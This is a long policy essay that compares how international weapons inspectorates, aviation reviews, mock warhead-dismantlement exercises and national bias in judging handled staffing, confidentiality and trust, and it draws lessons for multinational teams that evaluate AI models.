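Governments lent and paid nearly all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, which allowed a fast start. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC's assessment of both commissions, the first team was in Iraq within two months, and many countries offered their best experts. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and found enough evidence of a secret biological programme to make Iraq reveal parts of it.

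Borrowed staff had practical drawbacks. Chief inspectors got three days of training in Bahrain, and everyone else learned on the job. Governments sent less experienced people as the years passed. The same inspector was often unavailable for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that their predecessors already knew.

The greater damage was to UNSCOM's reputation. UNSCOM depended on a few governments to provide staff, equipment and, until 1996, much of its money. UNMOVIC describes a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under American and, to a lesser degree, British influence. Iraq accused it of caring more about intelligence gathering than disarmament, and for a time banned American inspectors.

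Iraq had its own reasons to discredit the inspectors, since it had systematically deceived them, as it admitted in the mid-1990s. But the accusation had some basis. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders.

Some of UNSCOM's senior people also held government posts. Charles Duelfer, the American deputy chairman who ran the commission in its last months, was on secondment from the State Department, as he explains in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000). In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) recalls serving as a commissioner while working at a senior level in the defence ministry of a permanent member of the Security Council. Neither arrangement was secret, and neither proves misconduct. Still, having 21 nationalities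 on the commission could not dispel the suspicion, because Iraq's complaint was about which governments controlled the staff and received the information.

### UNMOVIC's staff under UN contract

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and never returned. Britain and the Netherlands proposed a new commission, and the United States softened the proposal to address French and Russian concerns, according to the Washington Institute. The Security Council created the commission, UNMOVIC, a year after the bombing, with France, Russia and China abstaining.

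Under the new staffing rules in UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees covered by Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. Intelligence agencies could still give it information but could expect none in return. Iraqi oil exports funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, but Iraq could not choose the inspectors.

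The new commission trained all its inspectors for several weeks before they went to Iraq. It also bought most of its own equipment and built a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries, who joined on short UN contracts when it needed them.

The move from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC took time and lost experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to apply for the new posts in open competition. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. It also had the opposite timing problem from UNSCOM, because Iraq did not admit its inspectors until late 2002.

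UNMOVIC judges the change a success because, with inspectors from so many countries, Iraq could no longer accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda. It also says that colleagues from countries without weapons expertise brought a "diversity of viewpoint which could temper or alter judgments". This is one of the few direct statements by inspectors that mixing nationalities could change a team's conclusions, but the assessment contains no example of a judgement that changed.

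There are reasons to discount this verdict. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* describes its lessons chapter as the views of the inspectors themselves. UNMOVIC also inspected Iraq for less than four months, while US forces gathered in the Gulf. Iraq therefore had a strong motive to cooperate with inspectors, whoever paid them, and the period was too short for many scandals to develop.

Some national influence also remained under contracts. Members of UNMOVIC's advisory College of Commissioners served as individuals, but some expressed their governments' views and concerns. The assessment describes this as useful because it let the major powers comment on the inspections without running them. Very few states had people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, so UNMOVIC still depended on those states for the rarest skills.

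The contracts therefore dealt with one cause of distrust, the fear that inspectors answered first to their own governments, but they could not make governments act on the findings. In February 2003 UNMOVIC ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range of 150 km, and it had supervised the destruction of dozens of them by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March. It had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and wanted more time. The later American search found none either. In terms of the earlier worked example, UNMOVIC's reports did not move Washington or London across their thresholds.

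UNSCOM and UNMOVIC also had no clear end point for their work, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and then had to prove that none were left. South Africa and Libya admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to check their accounts, and those inspections went ahead without incident. The Acronym Institute wanted a permanent UN commission because inspectors whom states lend at short notice have uneven training and attract suspicions of bias. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 without replacing it.

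### Iran and the refusal of inspectors

The IAEA also employs its inspectors under rules against taking instructions from governments, but the inspected state can veto individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the agency needs Iran's consent to each inspector it designates. Iran may object when it receives the name or at any later time, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its 35-member Board of Governors.

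The rule gives states some protection against a spy or an incompetent inspector. Iran used it much more broadly in September 2023, when it withdrew the designations of several inspectors at once, soon after withdrawing another. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", the process that can turn uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. Grossi condemned the withdrawal but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

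Iran seems to have chosen which inspectors to remove by nationality. A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, which already had no American or British ones, according to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023). The Iranian foreign ministry called the measure retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports. It did not publicly accuse the inspectors of anything. Iran thus treated IAEA staff as representatives of their home countries.

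The remedy in the agreement was weak. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Iran's nuclear chief replied the same month that the country's position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That November Iran agreed only to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, a decision Grossi welcomed (IAEA, 2024). According to the agency's February 2025 report, Iran had still not reversed the earlier withdrawals.

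The harm to inspections is difficult to measure. Grossi said the loss affected them directly and severely, but published no example of anything the remaining inspectors missed. They could still do much of the basic accounting. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or about 98%. Losing enrichment specialists may have mattered more for harder judgements, such as whether a change in a plant's equipment made sense for its declared purpose.

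The present lack of access has another cause. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks of June 2025 began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November. The agency stopped work again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026.

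Inspectors have since visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr but not the bombed enrichment sites, and the IAEA can't say where the enriched uranium is. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which the agency would supervise the dilution of the stockpile, but they disagreed almost immediately about access (KBC, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*). By September, Western governments were telling the Board that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month.

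On 13 November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Gharibabadi also suggested that an inspection's real purpose would probably be to find out how well American weapons had worked.

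Whatever Iran's motives, an honest damage report could help the United States choose its next targets. The finding itself would be dangerous, whoever the inspectors were. CAISI's findings about ChatGPT Agent posed the same problem.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW also lets states refuse inspectors, but limits when they may do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out the procedure in its annex on verification:

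1. The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors with their names, nationalities and ranks.
2. The state has 30 days from acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing. The OPCW may send the others.
3. The state may object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it.
4. Once the state has notice of a particular inspection, it may not have any of the designated inspectors removed from that team.
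5. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general takes the matter to the organisation's Executive Council.

The fourth rule prevents a state from working out what the inspectors suspect by seeing which specialist is coming. It also stops a dispute about a person from delaying an inspection already under way.

States can get round the list in other ways. From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the leading technical expert on the OPCW team checking its declaration of chemical weapons. The OPCW would not send the team without its expert. This protected the principle that the inspected state does not pick the team, but formal consultations stalled for well over a year. In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA carried on with the inspectors it still had.

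Member states can also demand a challenge inspection at any site on another member's territory if they suspect a violation. The annex excludes nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. This is almost the reverse of the argument for mixed staffing in AI, that a suspicious government gains confidence when one of its own people takes part. The drafters seem to have worried less about gaining that confidence than about the accuser's nationals spying or exaggerating and the accused state's nationals protecting it.

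The accusing government may still propose an observer, who can accompany the inspectors with limited access but does not carry out the inspection. The accused state may refuse the observer, and the inspectors then record the refusal in their report. An AI agreement could copy this separation by having neutral evaluators run the test while a national observer watches. But nobody knows how well it would work in a real accusation, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

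The OPCW also has a practical way to protect trade secrets. When inspectors analyse a sample at a chemical plant, they can set the instrument's software to a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention, so the plant's commercial recipe stays hidden. This is an information barrier, a procedure or device that lets an inspector confirm a fact without seeing the secret data behind it.

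Employment by the organisation has not prevented disputes among inspectors. In 2019 internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and two former inspectors publicly challenged the official conclusion. An inquiry found that both had breached confidentiality, and the director-general said the evidence did not support their views. Russia and Syria used the dispute to attack the report. Letting inspectors publish a short dissent might have made the disagreement less useful to outsiders, but it could also have given Russia and Syria an official text to quote.

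### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

ABACC is the clearest case of two rivals checking each other directly. Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil had each developed uranium enrichment technology outside international inspection. Both denied wanting a bomb, but neither could be sure the other was telling the truth. In 1991, under civilian governments, they created ABACC to account for all the nuclear material in both countries. Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities.

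The agency has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro. Most of its inspectors work for the two countries' nuclear institutions. The countries propose inspectors, and a joint commission with two members from each country approves them. They answer to ABACC's secretariat during an inspection, then return to their usual jobs.

UNSCOM also borrowed its inspectors from governments, with much worse results, probably because its inspections were not reciprocal. Iraq did not inspect the governments that lent UNSCOM the most inspectors, so it could only lose from any spying. By contrast, a Brazilian inspector who abused a visit to an Argentine plant would invite the same treatment from the next Argentine team in Brazil. Nobody expects Brazilian officials to be neutral, and their divided loyalty even helps detect cheating because it gives them a motive to find missing Argentine uranium.

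Under this arrangement, the two governments could agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA therefore inspects both countries as well, under an agreement that the four parties signed in December 1991. Its inspections mean that other states don't have to take the two governments at their word, and the two countries still have their own inspections to rely on alongside the IAEA's.

Commercial and military secrets have caused friction even in nuclear inspections. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it wanted to protect their design. In 2004 the IAEA asked to see more. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the piping and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. Inspectors can still detect a large diversion by comparing how much uranium goes in with how much comes out, without knowing exactly how the centrifuges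 work.

ABACC is encouraging evidence, but it began under favourable conditions. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a nuclear weapon to give up, and their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, several years before formal inspections started. The agency therefore consolidated trust that political leaders had already begun to build. The United States and China have not reached that stage with AI, and each has much more to lose from a leak than Argentina or Brazil did.

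### Foreign regulators review the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and much of the world had relied on its judgement. In April 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) to examine how it had certified the aircraft.

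Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the review. Experts from the FAA and NASA worked with regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Of the five cases, this one is the closest to the oversight of AI developers, because the reviewers were studying software, a private company owned much of the relevant information, and one of the foreign participants came from China, the main strategic rival of the United States.

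Company secrets were a smaller obstacle than they would be in AI, partly because the US government had no comparable reason to fear that a Chinese official would leave with a working copy of the product. A foreign regulator normally validates an American aircraft certificate before its airlines may fly the type, and aviation agreements already provide for the exchange and protection of design data. The Chinese regulator had already done this for other Boeing aircraft. The reviewers also needed only enough information to find out who had known what about MCAS and which rules applied, and they explained this in their public report without printing the software's code.

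The October 2019 report found that Boeing had not presented MCAS in its certification documents as one complete function and had not kept its description up to date as the design changed. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, so its own specialists did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees doing this checking.

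The reviewers made 12 recommendations. The FAA's administrator thanked them for an unvarnished and independent review and promised to consider each one. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that strengthened the FAA's control over company employees who perform checks on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. Other investigations had reached similar conclusions by then, so only part of the credit belongs to the JATR.

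It is unclear how much the foreign members contributed to the report's frankness, because the chair was an American known for independence and the FAA was under heavy pressure after the crashes. But their participation made a whitewash harder, since any of nine authorities could have disowned the report.

Participation did not make the foreign authorities accept later American decisions. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 and the EU followed in January 2021, but China waited until December 2021. The JATR had no role in approving the aircraft's return, and China may have delayed for commercial or diplomatic reasons. Still, a government whose expert helps to diagnose a fault can want its own proof of the repair.

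The findings also show that information about MCAS was scattered among groups at the FAA that did not see the whole system. A multinational AI team could have the same problem if each member is allowed to read only part of the evidence. Someone on the team has to see all of it, or at least have the right to ask whether the separate pieces fit together.

### Employment in an AI team

The Iraqi experience suggests that a team should employ its own people, train them together and own its tools. Article 100 guards against instructions from governments, but an AI evaluator may hope for a job at the company under test or at its competitor. Contracts modelled on the article would therefore need to cover companies as well and include a cooling-off period.

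Funding could follow UNMOVIC's example. A compulsory levy, paid into a fund that developers did not control, would make them pay for inspections without letting them choose the inspectors. The team would also need its own testing software and, where possible, its own computers. OpenAI's outside assessors currently do much of their work with models and equipment the company provides.

No employment contract can prevent a team member from copying a model's weights. A chemical weapons inspector who changes sides can describe a factory, but someone still has to build it, whereas anyone who receives a copy of the weights can run the model with enough suitable chips. Good contracts therefore make a team more credible, but they don't make it safe to give the team the weights.

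Speed is a reason to borrow inspectors. UNSCOM got borrowed inspectors into Iraq within two months, while its successor, UNMOVIC, spent much longer on recruitment and training, though it was also waiting for Iraq's consent. Because developers release new AI models every few months, a body that began recruiting only after a dangerous model appeared would be too late. This supports the Acronym Institute's case for a permanent commission, or at least for a trained roster like UNMOVIC's.

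### The right to refuse an evaluator

Governments will insist on a right to refuse foreign evaluators, and developers can already refuse assessors. The OPCW's procedure is the better model because it requires objections before anyone knows which test an evaluator will run. It also suits AI testing because deadlines are short, and an argument about one person's background could easily use up the available time.

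The rule also has to protect scarce skills. Suppose an international team has 30 evaluators, of whom six can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and four of those six come from two countries. A state that refuses those four removes 13% of the team but 67% of its biological weapons specialists. Iran's withdrawals similarly removed specialists in enrichment.

An agreement could cap how many testers a host can refuse in each speciality and require the host to accept an equally qualified replacement. If the host accepted no replacement, the team would publish a statement that the test was incomplete. Governments might reject a strict cap because they could receive intelligence about a particular person at any time. They could keep the right to exclude someone immediately in an emergency, provided that the exclusion also paused the test. Without the pause, a host with something to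 hide could remove the best tester and use up the time allowed for the test.

### Confidentiality and reporting home

The IAEA's agreement with Iran forbids the agency from passing inspection information to any state, except for what its Board needs. Staff members receive only what their duties require. If Iran considers a design document especially sensitive, it can keep the document on its own premises and have inspectors examine it there.

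These terms differ from those assumed in the usual argument for mixed AI teams. A French inspector at the IAEA may not brief Paris on what is inside an Iranian plant. France is supposed to trust the agency's conclusion, not a private account from its citizen. The OPCW works similarly. Only ABACC has inspectors who return to jobs in the national body that wants the findings, and only ABACC gives the inspected side an equivalent view in exchange. An AI agreement would have to choose between these models. If members may report home, every host has to treat each foreign evaluator as a channel to that person's government. If they may not, much of the reassurance has to come from the institution's reputation, which a new body would not yet have.

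The practice of viewing secrets only on site carries over well to AI, where it matters more because files are so easy to copy. Sealed computing environments are a close parallel to blinded instruments. But nuclear and chemical inspectors usually deal with a government that has promised access and can order its companies to comply. American AI developers own most of the relevant secrets themselves, and they fear each other as well as China. An evaluator who worked with several companies would need separate records for each, and firm rules against using what one company had revealed to question another.

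### Cross-inspection and measurement

ABACC's form of cross-inspection requires both sides to have something to inspect and to accept the measurement. The United States and China could meet the first condition, since each has leading developers. American export rules would currently block sharing the raw results of many weapons tests, and China would presumably impose its own restrictions. A reciprocal agreement would need exemptions on both sides that start and end at the same time.

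The second condition is harder. The IAEA states its technical conclusion about an area as an amount of unaccounted-for material, with limits of accuracy. Even this figure can cause years of argument. Iran rejected the agency's calculation for uranium metal experiments conducted between 1995 and 2000, and the two sides were still exchanging letters about it in late 2024. But they could at least express their disagreement in kilograms, whereas AI has no comparable unit for danger. Even friendly institutes such as Singapore's and South Korea's can get quite different scores for the same model.

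Testing also has no clear end point. Evaluators who fail to find a dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, so a developer asked to prove that its model is harmless would be in a position rather like Iraq's. An agreement could avoid endless inspections by setting the tests, the amount of effort and the passing score in advance, but passing would not show that the model was safe.

The hardware is easier to count. Belfield points out that AI chip production is even more concentrated than production of nuclear goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He adds that the comparison with nuclear material would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

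Cross-inspection between rivals could therefore start with chips in declared data centres, where a Chinese and an American inspector could agree on a count without seeing a model. Multinational reviews of serious accidents, like the JATR, could also come early. They can examine decisions and records after the developer has fixed the fault, when the most dangerous details are less useful. Joint tests of unreleased models would have to wait for better agreement on what the scores mean.

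## Exercises and statistical studies of mixed teams and national bias

An inspectorate works under one staffing rule at a time, so nobody can say what UNSCOM would have reported from Iraq with a different team. Exercises and statistical studies come closer to isolating the effect of nationality. Governments have put a mixed crew on a warship and sent mixed inspection teams into mock weapons plants, and economists have compared the scores judges give compatriots and foreigners. None of this work involved AI, and the organisers of the exercises mostly wanted the exercises to succeed.

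### Seven nations on one destroyer

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force for NATO, a fleet of 25 ships, each with eight Polaris nuclear missiles and a crew from several member states. The allies disagreed about whether such crews could work. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (1963), President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the Pentagon to study an experimental ship that would test the idea. The ship was also meant to show that the United States was still interested in the idea, which made failure awkward. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Dean Rusk listed West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain as willing to take part. The Netherlands was undecided and later sent sailors, while Belgium declined.

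The trial ran for eighteen months from June 1964 on the destroyer USS Claude V. Ricketts, with about half the crew from the six allied navies. Stars and Stripes' *Destroyer with a Mixed Crew* (1964) describes the arrangements. Foreign sailors had to speak English before they could join. Officers arrived first, and the newcomers then spent several weeks working alongside the Americans they would replace. Sailors slept in quarters arranged by job, so men of seven nations sometimes shared one room. Each navy set the pay of its own men.

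The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, a magazine article on a website about the ship, adds that the captain handled disciplinary cases together with the senior officer from the offender's country. It also mentions a policy that no nation should provide more than 40% of any department. That limit can't have applied to the Americans, who made up about half the crew and so must have exceeded 40% in at least one department.

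The trial was meant to test whether the men could work together despite differences in pay, customs, food and religion. After five months in the Mediterranean, the captain, Thomas Fortson, said he was more convinced than ever that mixed crews were militarily feasible. But The Press' *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965) notes that he gave no immediate details, and the reporter judged morale by the crew's obvious high spirits. The secretary of the Navy, Paul Nitze, said the objective had been "singularly achieved". Both men belonged to the navy that ran the trial. NATO never built the fleet, but a later history, *'In Common Cause'* (Priest, 2005), also calls the trial a considerable success, while analysing inherent long-term disadvantages of crewing a ship this way.

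The Ricketts remained an American ship with an American captain and second-in-command, so the trial could not show how allies would share control of nuclear missiles. The closest equivalent in AI is a national institute that employs foreigners, such as UK AISI. The sailors also had a common interest in a safe ship, so a German who noticed an engine fault had no reason to hide it from an Italian. An evaluator who finds a fault in a model may have a reason to keep it from a foreign colleague.

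Some of the arrangements would still suit seconded evaluators. They would learn the host's testing software by working for a few weeks alongside the person they will replace, and handling discipline jointly would make it harder for the host to send an evaluator home for an unwelcome finding.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Mock inspections are more like evaluation because one side has something to hide. An inspector who watches a state dismantle a nuclear warhead needs to know that the container holds a real one, but the host can't reveal the design. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes their work as the first attempt by a nuclear and a non-nuclear state to collaborate on such research.

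They built an information barrier, in this case a radiation detector that gives only a yes or no answer. It works in four steps:

1. The detector measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container.
2. An electronic unit compares them with those expected from the declared material.
3. A green light means that the material is there. A red light means that it is absent or that there is too little of it.
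4. The unit deletes the measurements.

A coloured light is easy to fake, so each side needed to be able to trust the machine behind it. The two countries designed the machine jointly, and each built one from ordinary commercial parts arranged in modules. The inspectors could ask the host to swap a module, then take the removed one apart to look for changes. After a measurement, they could still examine every module except the data processor, presumably because it had handled the secret data.

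A single yes-or-no light reveals very little as long as the parties fix the criterion beforehand. If inspectors could choose a new threshold before each measurement, ten measurements would narrow an unknown quantity to about a thousandth of its original range (2^10 is 1,024). An AI test that reports only "pass" or "fail" has the same weakness. A developer who agrees to such a test in a sealed computing environment should also agree with the evaluators on how many times they may run it and which settings they may change.

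The second technique, managed access, is a set of procedures for letting outsiders into a host's secret site. In June 2009 the two countries tested it at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear state of "Torland" and the British played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The hosts asked for each inspector's CV, took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with a metal detector and had them notionally change clothes. Guards escorted them past covered equipment and marked-off areas. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read before anyone left.

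The hosts also supplied the instruments in the secure area and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. But the inspectors stuck glitter in a random pattern onto the hosts' seals and photographed it, so that a replaced seal would show a different pattern. An evaluator working on a developer's computers could similarly insist on adding something the developer can't predict, such as test questions chosen at the last moment.

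The British and Norwegian teams used both prototypes of the information barrier successfully. But the container held a cobalt-60 source, so there was no real warhead design to leak. Nobody checked during the exercise whether the hosts had tampered with the instruments they supplied, although tampering would be a suspicious inspector's main worry. The exercise therefore tested whether people could follow the procedures, but not whether the procedures would prevent cheating or spying.

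Even two close allies found it hard to maintain confidence in a verification process. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain played "Tachonia" and "Avalonia", two nuclear states that negotiated which instruments to use and then how to use them. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe a final visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted".

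### LETTERPRESS and the first NuDiVe exercise

In October 2017, two nuclear-armed states (Britain and the United States) and two non-nuclear states (Norway and Sweden) held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. Players followed warheads from their removal from service to their delivery for dismantling, compared them with warheads that would stay in service, and checked whether the site's declaration was complete.

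Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, report that the multilateral inspection body succeeded within the game and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed. While the evaluation was still under way, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) had already said that the work "will demonstrate that such collaboration is beneficial without promoting proliferation".

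France and Germany organised the next exercise, NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich in September 2019, with participants from 11 countries. They focused on the moment of dismantling because inspectors have to lose sight of the warhead just when the host has the most to protect, as an organiser explains in NTI's *Risky Business*. Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues (2020), in *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, conclude that nuclear and non-nuclear states can verify disarmament together. They helped to run the exercise, and their modest conclusion leaves open whether a mixed team does better than a national one.

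### The inspection that failed in 2022

The second NuDiVe exercise, in April 2022, is more informative because it went wrong and the organisers published a detailed account. They planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts, according to Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* records that experts from 11 countries played the two sides. The organisers put the teams in different hotels and seated them at separate lunch tables.

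The inspectors had better equipment than in 2019. One device stored the warhead's radiation pattern and later confirmed that the item was the same, without showing the pattern to anyone. To protect photographs and video, a host computed a digital fingerprint of each file while an inspector watched. Someone then relayed the fingerprint by voice to the inspectors' office, where the team could detect any later change to the file.

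The trouble began after the imaginary dismantling, when the nuclear material lay in an unsealed container:

1. The rules required the teams to seal the container at once in the dismantlement room.
2. The hosts wrongly believed that the only computer for the electronic seal was in the equipment room, and proposed taking the container there.
3. An inspector agreed without asking the team leader, although nobody had checked that room for hidden material or ways out.
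4. One inspector watched the sealing among up to six hosts.
5. The sealing computer failed, and technicians brought a spare that nobody had declared authentic.
6. One of the two cameras covering the room stopped working for a few minutes.

The next day the inspectors announced that they could not confirm the dismantling, because they could not rule out that a host leaning over the container had removed something or that someone had stuck material to the cart. They also did not want to rely fully on their own colleagues' account, because an inspector might have been distracted, coerced or bribed. The hosts were confident that nobody could have diverted any material. The two sides' accounts of the crucial decision also differ in Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, where the hosts write that they proposed moving the container and the inspectors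 write that a host instructed an inspector to move it.

Both teams were multinational, so nationality probably does not explain their opposite conclusions. Part of the difference was reasonable, since the hosts knew they had taken nothing and the inspectors could not know this. But people also defended their roles in their reports, despite having held them for less than a week. An evaluator's employer and task may therefore affect their judgement at least as much as their nationality does.

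The inspectors declined to give a clean report even though they had praised the hosts' cooperation and the result disappointed the organisers. This is encouraging in one respect, because a suspicious government would want its evaluator to do the same. However, nobody in the exercise risked a job, a promotion or an alliance by withholding a clean report.

### One inspector or two

The two teams argued all week about how many inspectors to allow. The detailed procedures allowed two for some tasks, but the shorter checklist allowed only one. The inspectors wanted a second person partly for safety, because they were overheating in their protective suits, and partly to have a witness in a dispute. The hosts first refused, then offered an extra host as a second observer. The inspectors rejected this because a host could not back up an inspector's version of events. The teams settled on a "floating"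 inspector who could watch over colleagues and give an opinion but not carry out checks.

The exercise's four independent evaluators, from Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States, thought there should always have been two inspectors. This conflicts with the earlier leak calculation, which supported admitting one well-placed foreign colleague rather than a delegation. With the same invented figures, a second foreign member raises the yearly chance of a leak from 7.7% to about 10.5%. The extra risk may be worth taking, because a lone foreign evaluator who disputes what happened in a secure room has nobody to back up their account against the host team's. The floating inspector is a useful compromise, since a second foreign evaluator could observe the tests and read the logs without handling the model.

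Friendliness caused some of the worst mistakes. The inspectors asked the hosts to copy data onto a storage device that the inspectors had brought, and the hosts plugged it in. Universität Hamburg calls this a serious breach, since nobody knew what was on the device. At an AI company, plugging in such a device could introduce malicious software or allow model weights to be stolen. As with the decision to move the container, both sides were trying to be helpful. Teams from friendly countries may need strict rules as much as teams from rival countries do.

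The evaluators blamed poor preparation above all. The teams had met before the 2019 exercise, but the pandemic prevented this in 2022, and several participants described themselves as novices in verification. Team leaders could not easily reach the people in the secure area. Participants also relied on the checklist without knowing the full procedures behind it. Evaluators had recommended more flexibility after the 2019 exercise, but after 2022 they wanted strict procedures and a controller who could step in. The organisers had changed the equipment, the documents and the participants between the two exercises, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which change caused the problems.

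### Judges who favour their compatriots

In judged sports, several judges score the same performance, so a researcher can compare a judge's mark for a compatriot with the rest of the panel's marks. The economist Eric Zitzewitz did this for ski jumping and figure skating in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), and found that judges in both sports gave their compatriots higher marks than the other judges did. The size of this bias seemed to depend on the stakes, how closely outsiders were watching and how subjective the marked element was.

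In ski jumping, the other judges marked athletes with a compatriot on the panel a little lower, which partly cancelled the favour. In figure skating, the other judges tended to mark such athletes higher, which suggests vote trading between countries. Zitzewitz links this difference to judges' careers. The central body that chose Olympic ski jumping judges was less likely to pick biased ones, while the national federations that chose figure skating judges were more likely to pick them.

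In *Competing Identities* (2018), Sandberg found that dressage judges also favour riders from their own country. Zitzewitz returned to figure skating in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), after the sport began hiding which judge gave which mark. The reform was meant to make deals harder to enforce, but the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly.

The studies suggest that it matters who appoints the evaluators on a mixed AI team. If home governments choose the evaluators and decide their next promotion, the arrangement resembles judging in figure skating. If the team recruits its own staff and records the scores each evaluator gives, it is closer to judging in ski jumping. That record should be open at least within the team, because anonymity would also protect biased evaluators.

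A model test is easier to check than the judging of a jump, which is over in seconds, because another evaluator can rerun the test or read its logs. National bias would have less room to affect an automatically scored test than decisions about how long to keep attacking a safeguard or whether an unclear answer counts as dangerous.

### Home countries in credit ratings

Sovereign credit ratings are grades for how likely a government is to repay its debts. They resemble safety evaluations more than sport does, because analysts combine data with judgement and governments care a lot about the result. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) compared nine agencies based in six countries, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States. It tested whether an agency rates its home country better than the country's economy and politics justify, allowing for how strict each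 agency is overall.

Economic and political conditions explained most of the variation, but agencies also favoured their home countries by roughly one step on the rating scale. They favoured countries with close economic or cultural ties to home as well. Geopolitical alignment did not seem to drive the effect, which grew after the global financial crisis began.

One step in a credit rating can matter if a country is near the line between safe and speculative debt. Similarly, a small favour could decide whether an AI model passes a safety threshold. But the study concerns the agency's home country, not the nationalities of its analysts, many of whom may be foreigners. It is therefore more relevant to a national institute such as CAISI or UK AISI than to one member of a mixed team. Hiring foreigners might not remove such a bias if the organisation's customers, owners and habits remain national.

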